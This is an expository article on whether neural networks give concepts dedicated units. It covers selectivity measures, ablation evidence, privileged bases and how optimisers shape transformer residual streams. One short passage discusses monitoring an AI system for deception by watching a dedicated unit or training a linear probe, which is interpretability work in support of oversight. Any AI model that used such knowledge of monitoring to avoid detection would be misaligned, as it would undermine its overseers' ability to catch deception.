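# When neural networks give a concept its own unit: the effects of architecture and training objective

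## Localist and distributed codes

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A layer is a row of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number for each input, its activation. The unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and puts the sum through an activation function $f$:

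$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The older sigmoid function converts any sum to a value between 0 and 1.

The weights start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them. The network processes some examples, and a training loss measures, in a single number, how far its outputs are from the wanted ones. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the loss, and training repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The designer chooses the number of layers and their width but gives no unit a function in advance, as Martin (2021) points out in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. If a trained network contains a unit for dogs, that unit acquired its function during training.

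A recurrent network feeds a layer's activations back in at the next step of a sequence, so its response to the current item depends on earlier ones. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in a text. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its own result back. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and pass it through a wide row of units with an activation function. A language model's "neurons" usually refers to these MLP units.

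### One unit or one pattern

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the definitions from which most later discussion starts. In a local (or localist) code, each concept has a unit of its own. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Here are four concepts coded over four units in both ways, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one:

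| Concept | Localist: unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 | Distributed: unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gorilla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| onion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| leek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the localist code, activity in unit 3 means an onion. Under the distributed code, activity in unit 2 could mean a chimpanzee or an onion, and telling which requires looking at the other units. A unit like this, which responds to unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

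Unit 1 of the distributed code responds to both chimpanzees and gorillas, so it cannot single out chimpanzees, but it detects apes perfectly. Whether a code is localist therefore depends on which concepts one considers. Spratling and Johnson (2004) illustrate this in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* with a network that has one unit per letter of the alphabet. When the input is one letter, one unit responds and the code looks local, but when the input is two letters, two units respond and the same network's code looks distributed. Spratling and Johnson conclude that a network can represent a whole stimulus in a distributed way and its parts locally at the same time.

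The psychologist Mike Page is a well-known defender of localist models. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (2017), he calls a model localist with respect to a class of things, such as words or faces, if every familiar member of the class has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. That unit may also respond to other things. In Page's example, a unit for a great-aunt would respond quite strongly to a grandmother who looks like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. A dedicated unit in the strict sense must respond to one concept and to nothing else the network distinguishes, which is a much harder test to pass. Some disagreements over whether a network "has localist units" arise because researchers applied different tests.

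### Selectivity and activity sparsity

Selectivity is how narrowly a single unit responds across inputs. Activity sparsity is how small a share of the units is active for a single input. The literature also calls these lifetime sparsity and population sparsity, respectively, which are easy to confuse. Földiák (2009), in *Neural coding*, illustrates the difference with a made-up example of ten stimuli and ten units, which Martin reproduces.

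| Stimulus | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 | u7 | u8 | u9 | u10 | Share of units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
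| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Share of stimuli | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | average 0.24 |

Each row of the table shows activity sparsity, or how few units a stimulus activates, and each column shows selectivity, or how few stimuli activate a unit. Stimulus 4 has the sparsest pattern in the table because it activates only u5. If u5 is the only active unit, the stimulus must therefore be 4. But u5 is not a detector for stimulus 4, because it also responds to stimuli 1, 5 and 9, which makes it one of the least selective units.

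The two averages must agree because both count the same 24 ones among the same hundred cells, but individual rows and columns can differ greatly. Suppose 90 units in a layer of 100 never respond, and each concept activates five of the other ten, which allows 252 different patterns. This code is sparse but not selective, because only 5% of the layer is active at any time, yet every working unit responds to half of all the concepts. In another layer of 100 units, shown 41 faces, 60 units might respond only to one's grandmother and the other 40 to one other face each. Every unit is then as selective as it could be, but a picture of the grandmother still activates 60% of the layer.

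So a penalty that makes a layer's activity sparse need not produce dedicated units. Selectivity also depends on whether we count pictures or classes. A unit that responds to every picture of a cat and to no picture of a dog is unselective among pictures but perfectly selective between the two classes. Real activations are also graded rather than binary, so measuring their selectivity takes more than counting ones.

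### A direction without a unit

A layer's activations define a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. In the distributed code for apes and vegetables, the sum of units 1 and 2 is 2 for a chimpanzee, 1 for a gorilla or an onion, and 0 for a leek. A threshold of 1.5 on this sum picks out the chimpanzee, which no single unit does. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations, finds such weights automatically.

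A cleaner case has two concepts, present with strengths $p$ and $q$, and two units whose activations may be negative:

$$u_1 = p + q, \qquad u_2 = p - q$$

Both units respond to both concepts, so neither concept has its own unit. But $u_1 + u_2 = 2p$ and $u_1 - u_2 = 2q$, so each concept has its own direction, the two directions are at right angles, and one can read either concept exactly while the other is present. A dedicated unit is a special case of a direction, with weight 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest.

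Nothing is crowded in this example, since there are as many units as concepts. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes much of this, because researchers often treat polysemantic units as proof of feature superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. It describes a small network with four ReLU units that learned to approximate the product of two independent numbers, $x$ and $y$. The network came close to using the identity

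$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

with units that approximated the two squares by straight-line pieces. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find units that respond to both and would call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. One could reply that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the natural concepts here and the units are fairly tidy after all. This is the ape problem again, and no measurement on the network alone decides it.

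### The case for each code

The debate over localist and distributed codes predates modern neural networks. In 1972, Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" treated the individual neuron as the brain's basic unit of computation, whereas a tradition going back to Charles Sherrington and Donald Hebb gave that role to populations of neurons. Barlow's view was less localist than the caricature in which a single cell represents one's grandmother. The obituary *Horace Barlow* (2021) describes "cardinal cells" that each stand for a combination of an object's features and together form a distributed representation of it.

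Hinton and colleagues made the classic case for distributed codes, which centres on generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and training strengthens the connection from each unit active for "chimpanzee" to whatever represents liking onions by, say, 0.5. In the distributed code above, the chimpanzee's two units now contribute 1.0 in total, and the gorilla, which shares unit 1, gets 0.5 without any training of its own. In the localist code, the gorilla gets 0. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections remove the association from the part of the pattern that all apes share and leave it on the part specific to chimpanzees. Shared units also cause interference, because the onion shares unit 2 with the chimpanzee and so also gets 0.5 for liking onions.

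Their second argument concerns damage. They trained a network to map 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, and it reached 99.9% correct. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than wiping out any one of them, a pattern known as graceful degradation. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those cases it produced exactly the meaning of another word. The middle layer had enough units to give each word its own, but training still produced a distributed code. This result comes from one small network with an unusual learning procedure.

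Distributed codes also have greater capacity. A hundred units can represent only a hundred concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they can form about 75 million patterns with five units active at a time. Hinton and colleagues analyzed a spatial version, in which on-off units signal the position of a dot in a space of $k$ dimensions. With one unit for each small, separate zone, accuracy grows only with the $k$th root of the number of units. With $n$ overlapping zones of radius $r$, accuracy grows as $n r^{k-1}$, because the pattern changes each time the dot crosses a zone boundary. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit specifies the dot's position less precisely. This works only while few dots are present at once. They concede that overlapping zones make the code worse if dots are so common that one-zone units would be active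 about half the time.

Even arbitrary pairings, where similarity is useless and a unit per word looks most natural, can work with shared units. Let each middle unit respond to $w$ words and support every feature of meaning that any of them has, and let a feature switch on only when all $u$ active units support it. If a share $p$ of words has a given feature, a wrong feature switches on with probability

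$$\left[1 - (1-p)^{w-1}\right]^u$$

With $p = 0.01$, $w = 20$ and $u = 10$, that is about one in 40 million.

Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* compares local and dense codes with a sparse code that lies between them. A local code learns fastest and can hold any number of items at once without interference, but it can represent very few states, does not generalise and does not tolerate damage. A dense code can represent the most states and tolerates damage best, but it learns slowly, its items interfere strongly, and it can hold only one at a time. A sparse code generalises as well as a dense one, learns quickly, limits interference, can hold several items at once and can store more memories than either of the others.

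The dense code can represent only one item at a time because blended patterns are ambiguous, a problem called the superposition catastrophe. In the ape code, a chimpanzee with a leek and a gorilla with an onion both activate all four units, so the code cannot distinguish them.

Localists dispute some of these ratings. When distributed models dominated the field, Page (2000) published a "localist manifesto", *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, which argued that localist models can have many of the properties credited to distributed ones and may also contain distributed codes. Having several units for the same face protects against the loss of one, and a unit that responds partially to similar faces allows some generalisation. Hinton and colleagues had already acknowledged that the two schemes are hard to separate clearly once activity spreads from a concept's unit to the units of similar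 concepts. Only the simplest local codes, with one unit per concept and no spread of activity, therefore neither generalise nor survive damage. The limit on capacity is harder to overcome, and duplicate units make it worse.

Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected instead to Page's proposal to build dedicated units into the network. They thought this left theorists too free to assume whatever representations suited them, and that networks should discover representations through learning. This makes the dispute an experimental question about which training conditions lead a network to form dedicated units on its own.

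*Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a commentary on the manifesto, argued that localist networks can be transparent, while distributed ones normally cannot be interpreted. Martin considers this too pessimistic, and the ten-unit example supports that view. Activity in u6 narrows the input to stimulus 7 or 9, and activity in u9 still rules out half the list. But a unit's activity does not show how the network uses it. If u6's outgoing connections are weak, u6 may contribute nothing to the response, even though its activity is informative to an observer.

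If an AI system had a dedicated unit for deception, someone monitoring the system could watch that unit's activation alone, after finding the unit and checking that it affects the system's behaviour. If the concept has only a direction, reading it requires weights over the whole layer, and a linear probe needs labelled examples to learn those weights.

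## How to tell whether a unit is dedicated to a concept

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, record the unit's activations, and compare those for a class $A$ with those for all other inputs. They use at least four formulas for this comparison, and a unit can look like a near-perfect detector under one and fail completely under another.

### Four measures

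The strictest comes from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. It is the gap between the weakest response to a member of the class and the strongest response to a non-member:

$$\text{gap} = \min_{x \in A} a(x) - \max_{x \notin A} a(x)$$

The gap is positive only if every member activates the unit more than every non-member does. Bowers's group at first called a unit localist if its gap exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Martin points out that their later papers used thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3.

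Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a class-selectivity index from neuroscience that compares averages instead of extremes:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean response to the class that drives it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean response to all the other classes. An index of 0.33 means that the unit's mean response to its top class is twice its mean response to the others.

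Precision is the share of a unit's strongest responses that belong to one class. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed people the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked what the images had in common. They called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of the images shared an object.

Martin proposed a fourth measure, maximum informedness. It tries every possible threshold $t$ and keeps the best result:

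$$\max_t \left[\,P(a > t \mid A) + P(a \le t \mid \text{not } A) - 1\,\right]$$

The first term, sensitivity, is the share of examples in the class for which the unit's activation is above the threshold. The second, specificity, is the share of all other examples for which it is below the threshold.

Suppose we show a unit 100 pictures, ten of them of cats, and get these responses:

| Activation | Cats | Other pictures |
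|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | 81 |

The mean response is 0.54 for cats and 0.02 for the rest, and the four scores are:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers's gap | 0 − 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Class-selectivity index | (0.54 − 0.02) / (0.54 + 0.02) | 0.93 |
| Precision, top five | 5 / 5 | 1.0 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 | 0.6 |

Precision is perfect because it doesn't count the five cats that produce little or no response. The index is high because most other pictures produce no response, which keeps the second average close to zero. The gap is negative because three cats produce no response. A single such cat would make it negative even if the other nine all scored 1.0.

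Martin calculated all four for 9,547 units from 78 small networks that had learned to classify irises, handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Martin counted negative gaps as zero, and 70% of the units scored exactly zero, although they differed greatly in other respects. Only 99 of the 4,194 units in the iris networks passed the threshold of 0.5, and none of the 5,353 units in the digit and clothing networks did. If the test were precision above 0.75, 97% of the iris units, 40% of the digit units and 32% of the clothing units would count as detectors.

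The other three measures have the opposite fault, since very different units reach the maximum. One unit in a digit network, active for only one image in the test set, scored 1.0 on both the index and precision but less than 0.001 on maximum informedness. Maximum informedness gives 1.0 to any unit that separates its class completely, whether the gap is 0.93 or less than 0.01. Martin suggests adding maximum informedness to the gap, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. For one clothing unit, the index, precision and maximum informedness each identified a different class.

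The choice of measure matters for any claim that a feature of a network makes its units more selective. In Martin's set, wider networks had less selective units as measured by the gap and maximum informedness, but width had no significant effect on the index or precision. The scores for precision and maximum informedness each had two peaks, but Martin found no sign that thresholds such as 0.5 and 0.75 separate a population of detectors from the other units. Martin therefore treats selectivity as a matter of degree.

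A newer measure uses the full distribution of a unit's activations. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, take the distribution $f_i$ of activations for each of $k$ concepts, average them into a mixture $M$, and calculate

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. This picks up differences that averages hide, but it is a questionable test of dedication. A unit with 14 distinct levels of activation for 14 concepts scores 1, although it is dedicated to none of them. A unit with one level for its own concept and another for the remaining 13 scores only about 0.31, unless it is completely silent for the 13, in which case a special rule gives it 1. The average neuron of the language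 model Gemma-2-2B scored 0.41 on a dataset with 14 classes.

### Supposed object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied the stricter measures to units that others had described as detectors. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across an image, so each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. They mainly studied AlexNet, a CNN that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and recorded 5,210 of its units while it processed the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly.

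None of these units had a positive gap. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit in an earlier layer looks like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of its 60 top-activating images show monarchs. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset, and the unit's activation is zero for another 72. Top-activating examples mislead because they leave out the monarchs the unit misses and the other pictures that activate it moderately.

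The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs. Both figures can be right because only about one in 580 of the photographs shows a monarch. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of the other 720,000 images exceed the threshold, but that could be up to about 130,000 images. Even a unit that responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other images would respond to almost six wrong images for every right one. The 99% figure therefore understates how well the unit distinguishes monarchs from other images, though anyone who took its activity as a sign of a monarch would still nearly always be wrong.

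Another popular method is to generate artificial images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues showed such images to volunteers. In two hidden layers, fewer than 5% of the units had images that at least 80% of viewers agreed showed some object. Even clear images could be misleading. Viewers saw dogs in the images for one unit, but computer monitors were the class that activated it most on average.

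These results are evidence that the network lacks detectors for its output classes. They are weaker evidence against dedicated units in general, because the monarch unit may respond reliably to a feature that has no label, perhaps a wing pattern found often on monarchs and sometimes on other things. Gale and colleagues accept that the unit responds to some unknown feature of this kind.

### Silent signals and untested stimuli

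A unit can also mark a class by switching off. The cleanest unit in Martin's thesis, from a clothing network, had an activation of 0 for every picture of one class and 1 for every other picture. It scored 0.14 or less on all four of the usual formulas, which reward high activation. It gets a perfect score if the comparison is reversed to test whether every member of the class falls below every non-member. Such units seem to be uncommon, since including them raised the average gap, precision and informedness by at most 0.02. The index is unsuitable for finding them, because it gives a perfect "off" score to any class with a mean activation of zero, even if several other classes also average zero.

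All these measures compare one concept with the rest as a group, so they also miss differences within that group. Martin describes a unit in one of Bowers's networks that was highly selective for words with the letter "l". Words beginning with "d" produced moderate activation and words beginning with "b" produced very little, so the unit carried information about those letters too.

A harder problem is that we can only test the concepts we have thought of. A dataset's class labels form a complete list, but there is no such list of the features a unit might respond to. Martin gives the example of a unit that responds only to cats and dogs with a visible collar. It would score poorly for "cat" and for "dog", and nobody would discover what it responds to without labelling collars.

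The reverse error is to call a unit dedicated when the test set lacked the other things that activate it. If a unit doesn't respond to any of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures without the concept, it could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, respond to as many as 0.3% of such pictures, or 3,000 in a million. A random sample also provides little evidence about unusual inputs, which may matter most.

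### Selective units and important units

To find out what a unit contributes to the output, researchers silence it, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. This is called ablation or lesioning.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective units "may be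 misleading".

Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. Martin plausibly explains this by noting that early units detect simple patterns, such as edges, that are useful for recognizing many classes, which makes the units unselective. Early layers also have fewer units (64 in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 512 in the last), so each is harder to replace. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes, and that their results may not apply to units selective for features.

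Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. If a network stops recognising one of 1,000 equally common classes, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

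Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, but they also found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class. The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look sizeable partly by chance, particularly in their ImageNet tests, where each class had 50 test images and one changed answer moved its accuracy by two points. But chance cannot plausibly explain a 23-point drop in a class with 200 images, and the classes damaged by removing the bed unit fit what it responds to.

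Martin tried the same analysis on a CNN with 704 units, trained on CIFAR-10, and the results were much less clear. The units whose removal most reduced accuracy on one class were generally those whose removal most reduced accuracy overall, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two losses. Removing one early unit made the network miss 77% of the deer it had previously recognised, but the unit was most selective for horses, and overall accuracy fell by 15%. Removing the unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.72 for cars, had no significant effect on any class.

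When a unit was removed, the class that lost the largest share of its correct answers was the one the unit was most selective for in only 17 to 20% of units across the whole network, depending on the selectivity measure. When Martin instead used the class that accounted for most of the new errors, agreement rose to 28 to 31%. To find specialised units, Martin looked for those whose removal made some class lose more than 5% of its correct answers and whose new errors came mostly from that class. Only 36 units, about 5%, qualified. Their average informedness was 0.32, slightly below the average for the whole network, and at most 15 of them were most selective for the class that lost those answers.

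The two studies may have reached different results because their networks had different numbers of units per class. Martin's network had about 70, while AlexNet has about 26 when it learns 365 places and fewer than ten when it learns 1,000 objects. Martin suggests that when a network has many units per class, the remaining units can often compensate for the loss of one. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of classes while keeping the network fixed. If it is right, a selective unit is more likely to be important in a network with few units per class.

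Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that removing single units can mislead when other units carry the same information, and that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. They instead trained networks with an extra term in the loss that raised or lowered the selectivity index. Lowering the index did little harm to accuracy, but raising it reduced accuracy considerably.

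The first half of this result is good evidence that image classifiers can work without class-selective units. The second half is less secure because, as Martin observes, a unit can reach a high index by responding to almost nothing. Training networks to raise the index may therefore have produced many nearly silent units. Timing may matter too. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

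### Evidence for a dedicated unit

A convincing claim that a unit is dedicated to a concept needs evidence that the unit responds selectively to that concept, that the network uses the unit, and that the same information is not available elsewhere in the network.

To show that a unit is selective, researchers should report sensitivity and specificity over its full range of activation, not just precision among its strongest responses. They should check whether it signals the concept by switching off, and test it on inputs that resemble the concept but don't belong to it. They should also report how common the concept was in the test set, because a unit whose detections are mostly correct when half the inputs contain the concept may give mostly false positives when only one in 1,000 does.

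If a network uses a unit mainly for one concept, ablating the unit should harm performance on that concept much more than on anything else. Fereidouni and colleagues measure this by subtracting the average loss of accuracy on other concepts from the loss on the target. A unit would score 28 if removing it lowered accuracy by 30 points on the target and 2 on the others, and zero if removing it lowered accuracy by 30 points on every concept. They applied the score to groups of neurons, but it works equally well for a single neuron.

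Duplication is the hardest possibility to rule out. If ablating a selective unit changes nothing, the network may not use the unit, or other units may be compensating for its loss. Removing several units together can help distinguish these cases. If the network loses the concept only after a handful of equally selective units are removed, the code may still be localist in Page's sense, with spare copies. If the network keeps the concept even then, and a linear probe can still read it from the remaining units, the information is distributed, and the selective unit is just a convenient place to read it. This seems roughly true of a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a text-generating network, and of some letter-selective units in networks trained to recall words.

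## Activation functions and why single units matter

Two units with activations $p+q$ and $p-q$ can store two concepts, $p$ and $q$, without giving either its own unit. Whether a network benefits from having one unit per concept depends largely on what it does with the activations next.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer has no activation function, so its activations are $h = Wx$, and the next layer computes $y = Vh$. Now choose any invertible matrix $R$, multiply the first set of weights by it, and multiply the second set by its inverse:

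$$y = (VR^{-1})(RW)x = VWx$$

The hidden activations change, but the output stays the same for every input, and so does the training loss.

For example, let two dedicated units have activations $h_1 = p$ and $h_2 = q$, and let the output be $3h_1 + h_2$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

$$h_1' = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2' = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the weights $2\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$ turn these back into $3p + q$. One network has two dedicated units and the other has none, but they behave identically. Infinitely many other angles would work too, so a linear network would end up with dedicated units only by luck.

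With a ReLU on both units, the original network computes $3\,\text{ReLU}(p) + \text{ReLU}(q)$, which is 5 when $p=1$ and $q=2$, and 3 when $p=0$ and $q=3$. In the rotated network, both inputs produce the same activations, $3/\sqrt{2}$ and 0, because $p+q$ is 3 in both cases and $p-q$ is negative. No choice of later weights can then produce 5 for one input and 3 for the other, so the rotation can't be undone.

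Some changes to a ReLU network still leave its output the same. We can swap two units along with their connections. We can also double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, a property that *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) applies to whole layers. Neither change mixes units, so a unit for onions still represents onions, but at a different position in the layer or on a different scale.

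Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the harmless changes for several activation functions:

| Activation function | Changes that later weights can undo |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible mixing of units |
| ReLU | Reordering units, rescaling them by positive factors |
| Sigmoid | Reordering units |
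| Bell curve | Reordering units, flipping the sign of their inputs |

A layer has a privileged basis when the architecture or the training makes single units special compared with arbitrary directions. For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues proved that only the unit axes are special in this way. Any finite set of directions must lie along those axes if it is preserved by every change to the layer that leaves the network's output the same. The proof doesn't show whether training will put a concept on one of the axes.

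### Whether representations follow the axes

Godfrey and colleagues tested this with network dissection, a method that counts the units whose responses match labelled visual concepts. In a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the count fell when they rotated the activations away from the units. In a version trained without the ReLUs at the end of each block, rotation made no difference to the count. In ConvNeXt, a classifier that also has no activation function at that point, rotation raised it. So single units were easier to interpret than mixtures of units only where an activation function acted on them. However, the two networks without the ReLUs had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so the count had less room to fall.

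In another experiment, they connected the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another, trained from different random initial weights. When they only reordered the units and rescaled them by positive factors at the connection, the combined network lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at most layers. When they used an unrestricted linear map instead, it lost almost no accuracy. Independently trained networks therefore seem to put much of the same information in matching units, but some of it is in combinations of units that differ between networks.

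A more direct test is to change the directions along which the activation function acts and see whether the activations align with the new ones. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. In one, the compressed layer had 24 units, but the tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, acted along 48 other directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and not around the units. The tanh came after the layer that Bird examined, so it couldn't have moved the activations directly and must have shaped the earlier weights during training.

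Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, then removed the special directions altogether. Ordinary tanh acts on each unit separately, while the replacement changes only the length of the whole activation vector and treats all directions alike:

$$f(x) = \tanh(\lVert x \rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

In networks with 18 units, activations formed narrow clusters around the unit axes when the networks used ordinary tanh, but smoother clouds with no consistent alignment when they used the direction-neutral version. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, differed from its own direction-neutral version in a similar way. The evidence is mainly density plots from small networks, but the difference was large. During training, the number of data points close to the planes between pairs of unit axes grew about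 a hundredfold with ordinary tanh and barely changed with the direction-neutral version.

However, some clusters lay halfway between two axes, and one of the five ordinary tanh networks had only clusters of this kind. Such a cluster involves two units equally, so neither unit is dedicated to it. A privileged basis therefore makes dedicated units possible but not certain. Dedicated units may also have a drawback, since Bird found preliminary signs that tighter clustering went with worse reconstruction.

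### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

A transformer's MLP layers apply an activation function to each unit, so they have a privileged basis. The residual stream should not have one, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a weight matrix. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the example of a system that stores "noun", "singular" and "animal" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With suitable changes to the weights, it could store "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2) and the others as similar mixtures without changing its outputs.

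In practice, the residual stream has special dimensions. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few dimensions hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. If concepts had arbitrary directions, each dimension would typically receive about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or under 3%, of a concept's strength. Yet a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with values beyond ±6, far out in the tails of the distribution.

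For a test that needs no such cut-off, they used kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right]^2}$$

The values of a vector that points in a random direction follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of about 3. If just one of 1,280 dimensions were active, the kurtosis would be almost 1,280. The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Kurtosis above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a privileged basis can also have a kurtosis of 3, since the strengths of the concepts might follow a bell curve.

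Elhage and colleagues then ruled out the obvious causes. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the activations, normally treats dimensions slightly differently, but the extreme values remained when they used a version that treats all directions alike. Rounding errors were another candidate, because computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers, but rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss.

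They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that use it. It performed as well as the original, and its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the rotated coordinates the layers computed in. When every read and write had a different rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished. The cause therefore had to be in how the layers learned together, and the leading candidate was Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights.

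Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and a running average $v$ of its square. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives every weight its own step size. On the first step, a gradient of (1, 0) produces a move of about $\eta$ along one axis. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves about $\eta$ along both, a total distance of $1.41\eta$. Plain gradient descent would move the same distance either way.

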